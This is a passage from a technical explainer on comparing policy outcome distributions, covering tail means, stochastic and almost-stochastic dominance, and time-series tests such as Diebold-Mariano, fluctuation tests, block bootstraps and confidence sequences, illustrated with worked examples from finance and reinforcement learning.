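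On the other side, *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) ran trading pipelines on simulated markets that offered no real opportunity for profit. Walk-forward tests of sound pipelines gave false alarms at close to the intended rate, such as 5.0% for one that tried to detect regimes and 6.5% for one that bet against recent price moves. A pipeline that searched the data for patterns produced findings that looked extremely significant on that data, but the walk-forward test rarely confirmed them. Testing in time order did not always prevent false alarms, however, and in a market that imitated the small-scale mechanics of trading, the pipeline that bet against recent moves raised one in every run.

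These results support walk-forward testing of a pipeline fixed in advance, but they do not refute López de Prado's complaint about researchers who run many walk-forward tests and report the best one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) raises the same concern and uses combinatorial cross-validation to estimate the probability that its trading agents are overfitted.

The most direct evidence on drift is Schnaubelt's simulation, in which cross-validation lost its advantage over forward schemes as the drift grew stronger. Li advises using both cross-validation and forward testing, but for different purposes. An operator can choose settings by purged or combinatorial cross-validation on the data available at each retraining date, then measure performance on later data not used to choose them. This step may still select poor settings if the process drifts, but the forward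 test results will include the effect of that mistake.

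## Comparing two outcome distributions

Running two policies on the same episodes produces two sets of outcomes, and which looks better depends on the measure. Suppose policy A earns −6, 2, 3, 4 or 7 per episode and policy B earns 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with the five outcomes equally likely in each case. Both policies average 2. When each policy's outcomes are ranked, A's is higher at four of the five ranks, but its worst outcome is 6 lower than B's. The measures below use progressively more of the distribution.

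### Averages, quantiles and tail means

Let Y be the outcome of an episode, with higher values better, and let F(y) be the probability that Y is at most y. The mean is E[Y]. The median is the middle outcome, 3 for A and 2 for B. It is one of the quantiles, which are defined by

Q(p) = the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ p.

The median is Q(0.5). Q(0.2) is −6 for A and 0 for B. A low quantile shows where the tail begins but not how far it extends. If A's worst outcome were −600 instead of −6, its Q(0.4) would still be 2.

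The tail mean, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(p) dp.

The worst 40% of A's outcomes are −6 and 2, which average −2. For B the figure is 0.5. If the cutoff falls inside an outcome, only the required part of its probability counts. The worst 30% for A consists of all of the −6 and half of the 2, so the tail mean is (0.2 × (−6) + 0.1 × 2)/0.3 = −3.33. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, work with an equivalent formula,

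CVaR_α = Q(α) − E[max(Q(α) − Y, 0)]/α,

in which the expectation is the average shortfall below the quantile. For A this gives 2 − 1.6/0.3, which is again −3.33.

Bourigault and colleagues also describe a case in which the tail mean ranks policies exactly as the mean does. Suppose each policy falls short of the best possible outcome, max, less often than α. The worst α share of outcomes then contains every failure plus some perfect runs, so the tail mean equals max − (max − mean)/α, which increases with the mean. If failures occur in 2% of episodes, an evaluator needs a tail level below 2% to tell a few severe failures from many mild ones.

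Downside variance averages the squared shortfalls below a target c:

E[min(Y − c, 0)²].

With a target of zero, the semivariance is 36/5 = 7.2 for A and 0 for B. The ordinary variances are 18.8 and 2, and more than a quarter of A's variance comes from its best outcome, 7. Large gains also inflated the ordinary variance of Zernikov's 2023 hedging policy.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
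| Median | 3 | 2 |
| Quantile at 20% | −6 | 0 |
| Tail mean, worst 40% | −2 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 18.8 | 2 |
| Downside variance, target 0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Chance of beating the other | 62% | 38% |

### How often one policy beats the other

The last row of the table is the probability of improvement, P(A > B) + ½P(A = B). If the two outcomes are drawn independently, there are 25 combinations. A wins 14 of them and ties three, which gives 15.5/25 = 0.62.

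When both policies face the same episodes, the probability that A beats B also depends on which outcomes occur together. If the episodes rank in the same order for both policies, A wins 80% of the time. If A's 2 coincides with B's 3, and A's 3 with B's 4, A wins only 40% of the time. *Betting on Bets* (Arnold, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one prospect pays 1/3 or 1 and another pays 0 or 2/3, all with probability one half. The first is better at every rank. It always wins if both pay their higher amounts together, but it wins only half the time if one pays its higher amount whenever the other pays its lower.

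The size of a win does not affect this measure, so A's loss by 6 counts no more than a loss by 1 would. The measure also does not always rank three or more policies consistently. For example, three policies could have equally likely outcomes {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. In independent draws, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

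### Performance profiles and first-order dominance

A performance profile shows the share of runs above each threshold τ. With K test windows and nₖ runs in window k, an estimate that gives every window equal weight is

P̂(τ) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ 1[yₖᵢ > τ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the run's outcome exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. For thresholds between −6 and 0, all of B's runs lie above the threshold and only 80% of A's do. From 1 up to 7, A's curve is higher. The two curves cross, so the better policy depends on the threshold.

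If the curves do not cross, the higher one has first-order dominance. Policy X dominates policy Y in this sense if

P(X > τ) ≥ P(Y > τ) for every τ,

with a strict inequality somewhere. Equivalently, every quantile of X is at least as high as the same quantile of Y. It follows that the mean and every tail mean are at least as high too. The reverse is not true, and Arnold and colleagues note that no finite list of comparisons of means, variances and other moments is enough to establish dominance.

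Dominance matters because, when X dominates Y in the first order, every user who prefers more to less and judges policies by expected utility either prefers X or is indifferent. Economists describe a user's preferences with a utility function u, which gives the value of each outcome to that user. *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) states the classical result that X dominates Y in the first order exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every non-decreasing u.

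### Second-order dominance

Many users also dislike risk, which means that each extra unit is worth no more to them than the one before. Their utility functions are concave. Restricting attention to these users allows more pairs of policies to be ranked. X dominates Y in the second order if

∫₀^p Q_X(t) dt ≥ ∫₀^p Q_Y(t) dt for every p between 0 and 1.

Dividing both sides by p turns each integral into a tail mean, so X must have at least as high a tail mean at every level. When each distribution has five equally likely outcomes, comparing running totals from the worst outcome upward is enough.

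| Outcomes included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

B's total is never lower, so B dominates A. Anyone who prefers higher outcomes and dislikes risk will therefore prefer B, even though A has the higher median and usually gives the better outcome. *Meyer risk measures* (2025) traces this approach to two 1969 papers, one by Hadar and Russell and the other by Hanoch and Levy.

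The definition implies that a policy cannot dominate another in the second order if its mean or its worst outcome is lower.

A common alternative is to score each policy by its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, point out that this score can contradict second-order dominance. For example, anyone who prefers more would choose a coin toss between 0 and 10 over a certain 0. But the toss has a mean and standard deviation of 5, so subtracting two standard deviations gives it a score of −5, while the certain 0 scores 0. The mean minus the average shortfall below the mean avoids this contradiction.

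### Almost-stochastic dominance

If B's best outcome drops from 4 to 3.9, its final running total falls to 9.9, below A's 10, and B no longer dominates. Almost no risk-averse user would switch to A because of this change. For example, a user who values gains at face value but counts each unit of loss as λ units would score A at (16 − 6λ)/5 and the altered B at 9.9/5. That user prefers B whenever λ exceeds 1.017, which includes anyone who weights losses 2% more heavily than gains.

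Leshno and Levy introduced almost-stochastic dominance for such cases. In one of their examples, a user chooses between a certain dollar and a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. The gamble does not dominate the certain dollar, because a user who gets no benefit from money beyond the first dollar would choose the certain dollar. Leshno and Levy think such preferences are too extreme to consider.

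To measure how close X comes to first-order dominance, they compare areas between the two cumulative distributions. The violation ratio is

ε = ∫ max(F_X(t) − F_Y(t), 0) dt / ∫ |F_X(t) − F_Y(t)| dt.

ε is 0 if X dominates and 1 if Y does. For the million-dollar gamble it is about one in a hundred million. In another of their examples, stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% otherwise, while bonds return 7% with probability 0.4 and 9% otherwise. The area between the two cumulative distributions is 0.2 where stocks are worse and 3.3 where they are better, so ε = 0.2/(0.2 + 3.3) = 0.057.

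*Almost Dominance* (2023) restates Leshno and Levy's theorem that the violation ratio is at most ε if and only if all users in a restricted class agree on which distribution is better. The class contains users for whom the largest value of an extra unit, anywhere in the range, is at most (1 − ε)/ε times the smallest. This limit is 16.5 for the stocks, so a user prefers them if an extra percentage point is never more than 16.5 times as valuable to that user at one return as at another.

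Choosing the cutoff for ε requires judgement. Leshno and Levy argue that over long enough horizons nearly everyone should prefer the stocks. But under a standard form of risk aversion, in which attitudes to proportional gains and losses do not depend on wealth, anyone who prefers the bonds for one period prefers them for any number of periods. Leshno and Levy call such preferences extreme, and concede that this label is rather subjective.

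Another limitation follows from the work of Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*. Their index for first-order dominance consists of the difference in means and the total area W between the distributions. The violation ratio can be calculated from these two numbers:

ε = ½ − (mean of X − mean of Y)/(2W).

The area version is below one half only if X has the higher mean, so it never favours a policy with a lower mean, however much safer that policy is. It gives exactly 0.5 for the original A and B.

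Machine-learning researchers mostly use a different version, which Eustasio del Barrio and colleagues proposed in 2018. It squares the differences between quantiles:

ε = ∫ max(Q_Y(p) − Q_X(p), 0)² dp / ∫ (Q_X(p) − Q_Y(p))² dp.

For B against A, the squared shortfalls add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12 and the total is 48, so ε = 0.25. Squaring gives more weight to A's single deficit of 6 than to its four smaller advantages. If B's best outcome is lowered to 3.9, the area version narrowly favours A, which has the higher mean, but the squared version still favours B. A report of "almost-stochastic dominance" should therefore state which ratio it uses. The theorem about users applies only to the area version.

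For second-order dominance, Nitsure and colleagues apply the same squared formula to the integrated quantiles, ∫₀^p Q(t) dt. The altered B has a violation ratio against A of about 0.0000014, which matches the impression that almost nothing has changed. Risk-averse users can still disagree, since someone who is indifferent to risk prefers A by 0.02.

The second order also has an area version, but its value can depend on an arbitrary choice of outcome range. Baíllo and colleagues note that when the means differ, the area between the integrated distributions is infinite unless outcomes are confined to a bounded range. For A and the altered B, the ratio is 0.0001 if the range runs from −6 to 7. Extending the range to 100, where neither policy ever has an outcome, raises the ratio to 0.18. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to Leshno and Levy's main second-order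 theorem and corrects the definition. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a further variant that excludes extremely risk-averse users.

### Use in machine learning

Researchers adopted these measures in machine learning because training is random. In *Deep Dominance*, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) argued that comparing one score per neural network may only reveal who happened to train a better version. They reanalysed 510 comparisons of language-processing models, each with scores from many seeds and settings. A test for strict first-order dominance decided 0.98% of the comparisons, a rule requiring both a higher mean and a lower standard deviation decided 49.01%, and almost-stochastic dominance with the squared ratio decided all of them.

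The method reaches a decision in 100% of cases because of how the ratio is defined. The ratio for X against Y and the ratio for Y against X add up to 1, so one of them is always below 0.5 unless they are equal. The 100% therefore does not show that the decisions were right. The size of the ratio is more useful, because a value of 0.45 indicates a much weaker advantage than 0.02. The software package *deep-significance* (2022) later made this method easier to apply.

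*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) brought performance profiles into reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error. Researchers typically trained each algorithm three to ten times per task and reported a mean or median over tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that the median was still quite uncertain with 50 runs. The median would also stay the same if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games.

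"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends reporting performance profiles together with three summary measures, including the probability of improvement, which is the chance that one algorithm outperforms another. On the Procgen benchmark, this probability was only 50–70% for many published improvements, and in one case the newer algorithm had just a 40–50% chance of beating the older one.

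The second is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is more stable than the median and less affected by outliers than the mean. It is 3 for A and 2 for B, because trimming removes A's −6. Trimming may suit a benchmark where one odd game would otherwise dominate the average, but it is a poor choice for a hedger whose main concern is the −6.

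The third measure is the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. At a target of 1, it is 1.4 for A and 0.2 for B. One policy dominates another in the second order exactly when its optimality gap is at least as small at every target.

Nitsure and colleagues applied second-order dominance to language models. They combined eight automatic quality measures into one score per answer, so each answer served as an episode, and compared the models' score distributions on 5,000 samples. To rank several models without choosing a cutoff, they averaged each model's violation ratios against all the others. One model, Flan-T5, ranked close to last by dominance but sixth by average win rate, which does not reflect how bad the failures are. However, the averaged ratios depend on which models are included, so adding one can change the order of the others.

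Combining several measures into one score also hides how they vary together. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares them jointly. One model dominates another if their outcomes can be paired so that the first is at least as good on every measure in every pair. A bank could use this to compare hedging losses and trading costs together. But with d measures and n observations, the estimation error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving it with four measures takes 16 times as much data. Rioux and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the pairing problem, which restores the usual n^(−1/2) rate but changes the quantity being estimated.

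Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that many studies still give only the uncertainty of the average, which shrinks as runs are added even if the runs differ widely. They trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, and only about 32% of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, but a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include those failures.

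Tanaka and Mahmood prefer a single number to performance profiles, because profiles for every algorithm and task would have required more than a hundred plots. Their measure is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores. It is convenient for finding unstable algorithms, but it leaves out the worst 5% of runs and does not distinguish unusually good results from unusually bad ones.

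*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) uses the probability of improvement and counts ties as half, as in the calculation for A and B. It also reports a "probability of dominance", which is the chance that one method beats all the others and is unrelated to stochastic dominance. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses stochastic dominance to compare whole distributions of harm scores when training language models, on the grounds that a limit on average harm is often inadequate when rare, severe cases matter.

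### Why compare whole distributions

If evaluators publish the full distribution of outcomes and not only the mean, users with different aims can draw conclusions from the same evaluation by their own criteria instead of one the evaluator chose.

If one policy dominates another within every regime, it also dominates under any mix of those regimes, as long as both policies face the same mix. This holds for first- and second-order dominance because pooling averages the regimes' outcome distributions. The comparison therefore doesn't require a forecast of how often each regime will occur, but it covers only regimes observed in the evaluation.

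A tail mean at a single level does not have this property. Suppose that in crises A earns 0 or 10 with equal probability and B always earns 1, while both earn 100 in calm periods. The worst half of crisis outcomes averages 0 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks higher in crises, and the two tie in calm periods. But if half of all episodes fall in crises, the worst half of the pooled outcomes is all the crisis episodes, where A averages 5 and B averages 1, so the ranking reverses even though both policies face identical conditions.

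Dominance often gives no ranking, which critics count against it. Agarwal and colleagues rarely observed it on benchmarks with many tasks, and Dror and colleagues found strict dominance in only about five of 510 comparisons. But when two profiles cross, reasonable users can disagree about which is better, and a method that always picked a winner would hide this. The crossing point shows what they disagree about. An evaluator can then check whether second-order dominance holds, or measure how small the violation is.

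The lack of a ranking may also come from considering a policy's outcomes apart from the user's other risks. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that if two prospects have equal means and different variances, adding the same independent risk to both can make the less variable one dominate in the second order. If the means differ, a user who respects first-order dominance will choose the prospect with the higher mean when facing some sufficiently large background risks. A bank with large enough unrelated risks might therefore reasonably choose A over the altered B because A's mean is 0.02 higher. But the result requires the background risks to be independent, and a bank's hedging losses in a crash are likely to coincide with its other losses.

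A more practical objection is that tail estimates rest on few observations. If outcomes are independent and normally distributed, estimating the mean of the worst 5% takes about six times as many episodes as estimating the overall mean with the same standard error, and the worst 1% takes about 21 times as many. Financial data usually violate these assumptions, because outcomes have heavier tails and many episodes share a market path. Strict second-order dominance is especially fragile, since the worst observed outcome alone can rule it out. Baíllo and colleagues explain that no sample can prove strict dominance, because a pair of distributions with dominance generally has pairs without it arbitrarily close by. Suitable significance tests can support almost-dominance.

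One answer is to use a less extreme tail, such as the worst 20%, and to state how many separate periods contributed to it. Better sampling also helps if a simulator is available, though neither remedy adds crises to a historical record. Bourigault and colleagues use a short pilot to estimate how strongly uncertainty about each situation and action affects the tail mean, then sample most where the effect is largest. On a small navigation task, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs using the same simulation budget. A pilot can miss a rare but serious outcome, so they also developed a version that reserves part of the budget for frequently visited situations.

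The remaining objection is that an operator can deploy only one policy and needs a single criterion to choose it. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) used violations of first-order dominance to infer what an expert was trying to achieve. They could not train a policy directly on the corresponding objective, so in most experiments they maximized the mean of the worst 5% instead. A single criterion is often unavoidable, but dominance is still useful beforehand because it removes policies that no user in the chosen class would prefer. For the policies that remain, the operator should fix the criterion before seeing the results, since A has the better median and B has the better tail mean.

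Even a complete distribution omits the order of the outcomes. If A's −6 came in the first of five test windows, the retraining procedure may have adapted since then, but if it came in the last, the policy may be failing now. Run and Ding recommend reporting performance over the policy's whole period of use and its recovery after each change, which requires plotting the outcomes by date alongside their distribution.

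## Statistical tests when outcomes are dependent and drifting

Suppose two policies, A and B, run on the same dates. Let dₜ be B's loss on date t minus A's, so a positive value favours A. If the average dₜ is positive, A did better over the test period, but this could be luck. Judging how likely that is takes more care than usual, because differences on nearby dates tend to be similar and their expected value can change over time.

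### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. With T dates and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

DM = √T · d̄ / σ̂.

In a long record, values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. σ̂² estimates the long-run variance, which is

σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

where γ₀ is the variance of a single difference and γₗ is the covariance between differences l dates apart.

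If the differences are independent, the long-run variance is γ₀. If instead consecutive differences have a correlation of 0.6, those two days apart 0.36, and so on, the long-run variance is (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 times γ₀, so 250 trading days give as much information about the average as roughly 62 independent days. If d̄ is 0.2 and a single difference has a standard deviation of 1, the statistic is 1.58. Someone who ignored the dependence would calculate 3.16 and conclude that A is better. When two policies are equally good, that mistake produces a "significant" difference about 33% of the time instead of 5%.

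The covariances are unknown, so analysts estimate them from the same record. A common estimate gives less weight to longer lags and stops at a chosen limit M:

σ̂² = c₀ + 2 Σ (1 − l/M)cₗ, summed from l = 1 to M − 1,

where cₗ is the sample covariance at lag l. In the example, M = 5 gives about 2.6γ₀ on average instead of 4γ₀, and the test still rejects a true hypothesis about 11% of the time. A larger M reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier.

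### Resampling blocks of time

The formula above works for an average. For a tail mean or a violation ratio, it is usually easier to use a bootstrap, which draws many artificial records from the real one and measures how much the result varies between them. Drawing single days at random would destroy the dependence between neighbours, so the moving-block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive days:

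1. Choose a block length b.
2. Draw blocks of b consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until the artificial record is as long as the real one. Keep both policies' outcomes for each date together.
3. Calculate the measure of interest on the artificial record.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval.

A circular version joins the end of the record to its start, so the first and last dates are drawn as often as the others.

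Resampling in blocks preserves the dependence within each block but loses it where blocks are joined. With a correlation of 0.6 between consecutive days, blocks of 5 days give intervals for the average that are about 19% too narrow, and blocks of 20 days give intervals about 5% too narrow. But 250 days contain only twelve non-overlapping blocks of 20, so the width of the interval becomes uncertain.

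A two-stage bootstrap is better suited to a rolling evaluation with many episodes in each test window. It first draws whole calendar windows with replacement, then draws episodes with replacement within each chosen window. The first stage captures the variation between periods. If several episodes share the same dates, as Zernikov's options do, the second stage should draw those episodes together as a group.

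The first stage needs a reasonable number of windows. With K windows, it shrinks the standard error from differences between windows by a factor of about √((K − 1)/K), an understatement of 5% for ten windows and 18% for three. Rare events are a bigger problem. If one of ten windows was a crisis, about 35% of the artificial records contain no crisis, so the interval for a tail mean is very wide. If the real record has no crisis, none of the artificial ones do either, and the interval may be misleadingly narrow.

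### Convertible bonds in three half-years

The owner of a convertible bond can exchange it for shares. In *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict each bond's price on the next trading day. The benchmark was a forecast that the price would not change. They retrained twice, each time adding another half-year of data, and tested each version on the following half-year. The table shows how much the networks reduced squared error relative to the benchmark, with 95% intervals.

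| Test period | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Jul – Dec 2024 | 0.45% (−0.64 to 1.36) | 0.48% (−0.35 to 1.27) |
| Jan – Jun 2025 | −0.35% (−1.81 to 0.74) | −0.42% (−2.34 to 1.10) |
| Jul – Dec 2025 | −0.78% (−1.81 to 0.45) | −2.38% (−4.56 to −0.17) |
| All three | −0.35% (−1.10 to 0.40) | −1.16% (−2.53 to 0.09) |

A study that stopped in December 2024 could have reported a small gain for both networks. Both then did worse than the benchmark in each of the next two half-years.

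The test periods contain 29,350 forecasts but only 365 trading days, and news that moves the whole market affects all the bonds at once. Zhong and colleagues therefore averaged the loss differences across bonds for each day before testing, and their bootstrap drew blocks of ten whole trading days. In a separate 18-month test, varying the allowed dependence from 0 to 20 days barely changed the small network's p-value, which stayed between 0.42 and 0.47. Dependence between bonds on the same day probably mattered most.

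The reversal is weaker evidence of change than it looks. None of the gains in 2024 was significant, so for the small network all three results are compatible with a constant difference of about zero. For the large network, the first and last results differ by roughly 2.4 standard errors, but that is the largest of the three pairwise differences. The interval for the last half-year excludes zero, but a test of the average difference over the same period gives p = 0.069. A half-year contains only about twelve blocks, so neither result is strong evidence.

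Zhong and colleagues also point out that their bootstrap resamples saved forecasts without retraining the networks. The intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty from training and from choosing a model.

### The fluctuation test

To find out whether one policy was better for only part of the record, an analyst can plot a rolling average of the differences. Such a plot nearly always shows some ups and downs, even when nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, worked out how large these swings must be to count as evidence. Their fluctuation test has four steps:

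1. Calculate the difference dₜ for each of the P test dates.
2. Choose a window of m dates. For each possible position of the window, add up the m differences and divide by σ̂√m, where σ̂² is the long-run variance estimated from the whole test period.
3. Plot the results against the date at the centre of the window.
4. Draw a band at ±k. If the path leaves the band anywhere, reject the hypothesis that the two policies had the same expected loss on every date.

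The band is wider than ±1.96 because the path can cross it at many points. At the 5% level, k is 3.39 if the window covers a tenth of the test period, 3.01 if it covers three tenths, and 2.78 if it covers half.

Suppose A is better by 0.5 on each of the first 100 dates and worse by 0.5 on each of the next 100, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The expected average difference over all 200 dates is zero, so a full-sample test would detect a difference only by chance. If σ is known to be 1, the test statistic for a 60-date window entirely in the first half has an expected value of 60 × 0.5/√60 = 3.87. For a window entirely in the second half, the expected value is −3.87. Both values are outside the band of ±3.01.

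*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) compares two models of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One predicts the rate from the difference between British and American interest rates, and the other predicts no change. Over the whole sample, their mean squared errors are 0.0249 and 0.0245, and standard tests find no significant difference. The fluctuation test indicates that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

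A policy that is better by 0.5 throughout also has an expected path at 3.87, so leaving the band does not by itself show that anything changed. Giacomini and Rossi's second test, for a single change at an unknown date, helps to distinguish a constant advantage from a reversal. The fluctuation test also gives limited information about the present. With a 60-date window, the last point on the path averages the latest 60 dates, so a reversal ten dates ago would hardly show.

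Changes in volatility can cause false alarms. The test allows the variance of the differences to change over time, but it divides every window by the same σ̂. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 during 60 of the 200 dates and 1 otherwise. Even if the policies are equally good, the window covering those 60 dates has about a 6% chance of leaving the band, and the remaining windows raise the overall chance of a false alarm further. Giacomini and Rossi describe a bootstrap for this case that multiplies each difference by a random normal number.

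### Why a large change can be hard to detect

Estimating the long-run variance can also hide a reversal. In the reversal example, the differences are mostly positive for 100 dates and mostly negative for the next 100. If the estimate of σ² assumes a constant mean, this shift appears as strong autocorrelation. With M = 5, σ̂ rises from 1 to about 1.5 and the peak of the path falls from 3.87 to about 2.6, which is inside the band. With M = 10, the expected peak stays below about 2.5 however large the reversal is, because a larger reversal also increases σ̂.

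Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, simulated a change two thirds of the way through the test period. With a window of three tenths of the period, the fluctuation test detected the change at most about 85% of the time, and this rate fell to about 70% as the change grew. With a window of seven tenths, it never detected the change more than about 15% of the time. They attribute the better results in Giacomini and Rossi's published simulations to an assumption that the differences were uncorrelated.

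That assumption is risky too. When Martins and Perron simulated differences with a correlation of 0.75 and allowed for only two lags, all the tests they considered rejected a true hypothesis nearly 70% of the time.

Their preferred alternative, UDmax, looks for up to five changes in the average difference and estimates the variance after allowing for them. In their simulations, its chance of detecting a change rose towards 100% as the change grew. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is constant, which need not mean zero. If UDmax finds no change, they recommend following it with an ordinary test of equal average performance. They report a false-alarm rate of just under 5% for this two-step strategy, but that figure counts only false alarms from the second step. If the policies are always equally good and the two tests are independent, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one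 false alarm is 9.75%.

Martins and Perron also reanalysed an earlier version of the sterling example. The UDmax test gave strong evidence that the relative performance of the two models had changed, but they found no evidence that the interest-rate model was significantly better in any part of the sample. Rossi's later survey still reports an advantage in the mid-1980s, so the conclusion seems to depend on how one estimates the variance.

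### Short, extreme events

A crisis may last only a few observations. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove that a single very large difference can leave the Diebold-Mariano test with no power. If one difference of size s among T observations is much larger than all the others together, the average is about s/T and the estimated standard deviation is about s/√T. The statistic is then about √T × (s/T)/(s/√T) = 1, however large s is.

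This can happen even when the extreme observation favours the better policy. Suppose A is better by 0.5 on average over 100 dates, with a standard deviation of 1, so the statistic is 5. If A instead wins by 100 on one of those dates, the statistic drops to about 1.5. A's average lead has grown, but it is no longer statistically significant. The fluctuation test has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of variance estimate.

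Iacone and colleagues compared professional forecasts of US economic growth with a naive benchmark. Both the Diebold-Mariano test and the fluctuation test favour the professionals if the COVID-19 period is excluded, but neither does if it is included, even though the disruption mostly affected only two or three quarters.

They recommend leaving such periods out of the pooled test and examining them separately. If the date of the event is known, one can compare that date's squared deviation from the average difference with those of all other dates. The event is unusual at the 5% level if its squared deviation exceeds 95% of the others. This comparison requires the differences on the other dates to be stationary, a stronger condition than the Diebold-Mariano test needs in Giacomini and White's framework.

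Removing the crisis makes sense when comparing policies in ordinary times. For a hedger, it would remove some of the most important evidence, so the crisis results need to appear next to the pooled test. The rule for what counts as a crisis should also be fixed beforehand, so that an analyst can't drop whichever weeks hurt the favoured policy.

A few extreme outcomes also dominated the 18-month test of convertible bonds. Five bonds, whose prices had jumped by 25 to 50 yuan in a single day, accounted for 74.4% of the extra squared error among the bonds for which the small network did worse than the benchmark.

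### Bounding the average difference so far

The tests above are valid for one look at a record of fixed length. An operator who checks every week and stops at the first significant result will find false differences far more than 5% of the time. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each date. With probability 95%, every interval contains its target, so the operator can check as often as they like and stop at any time.

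The target at date t is

Δₜ = (1/t) Σ E[dᵢ | everything known just before date i],

with the sum running from i = 1 to t. This is the average expected advantage of A up to now, and it can move as conditions change. The actual average d̄ₜ differs from Δₜ only through surprises, meaning the part of each outcome that nobody could have predicted from the information available just before it.

Choe and Ramdas construct a bet on these surprises. Its value starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, whatever process generates the data. By Ville's inequality, this value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limits how far the surprises can accumulate, and therefore how far d̄ₜ can be from Δₜ at any date.

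If the differences always lie between −1 and 1, one version of the interval is d̄ₜ plus or minus

√((t + ρ) log((t + ρ)/(0.05²ρ))) / t,

where ρ is a number chosen in advance that determines when the interval is tightest. With ρ = 100, the margin after 1,000 dates is 0.096. An ordinary interval calculated once would have a margin of at most 0.062, so the freedom to look at any time makes the interval about one and a half times as wide. Choe and Ramdas's main version uses the observed variation of the differences and is narrower when they are usually small.

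They applied it to forecasts of 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. After about 10,000 games, the intervals indicated that Las Vegas betting odds had been more accurate on average than the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight.

The method does not assume stationarity or require an estimate of a long-run variance, because drift and dependence change the quantity being estimated but do not invalidate the interval. The result applies only to the dates in the record. Suppose A's expected advantage is 0.1 for 1,000 dates and −0.1 from then on. At date 1,500, A has been the worse policy for 500 dates, but Δₜ is still (100 − 50)/1,500 = 0.033. An interval entirely above zero would be correct, but anyone who used it to choose a policy for date 1,501 would choose the wrong one. Predicting the next period requires an assumption about how the future resembles the past, which the method does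 not make.

The differences must also have known bounds. Hedging losses have no natural limit, and capping them would hide the losses that matter most. Choe and Ramdas offer a version without bounds, but it is only approximately valid and needs a long record. They also treat forecasts several periods ahead separately, which is relevant to overlapping 21-day episodes.

Testing the average difference avoids a misleading conclusion that can come from testing a stricter hypothesis. Suppose A is better by 0.1 every Sunday and worse by 1 on all other days. A powerful test will reject the hypothesis that A is never better, which could suggest that A is the better policy, although it is worse by 0.84 on average.

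### Tests for dominance

For first-order dominance, the natural statistic is the largest violation. If F_A(z) and F_B(z) are the observed shares of outcomes at or below z, the claim that A dominates B looks doubtful when

D = √T × the largest value of F_A(z) − F_B(z)

is large. The critical value depends on both outcome distributions, on how the policies' outcomes move together and on dependence over time, so no single table of values will do.

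Oliver Linton, Esfandiar Maasoumi and Yoon-Jae Whang proposed subsampling as a solution in *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (2005). They recalculate the statistic on every run of b consecutive dates, replacing √T with √b, and use the 95th percentile of these values as the critical value. Each run is a real stretch of history, so it preserves both kinds of dependence. If A does not dominate B, D grows in proportion to √T, while the values from the short runs grow only with √b. With 1,000 dates and runs of 50, √T is about 4.5 times √b. Given enough dates, the test therefore detects a clear violation. The method also works for second-order dominance.

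Subsampling requires stationarity. If A dominates B in calm periods but not in crises, the test statistic has different distributions in short runs from the two regimes, so its 95th percentile across those runs is not a reliable critical value for the whole record.

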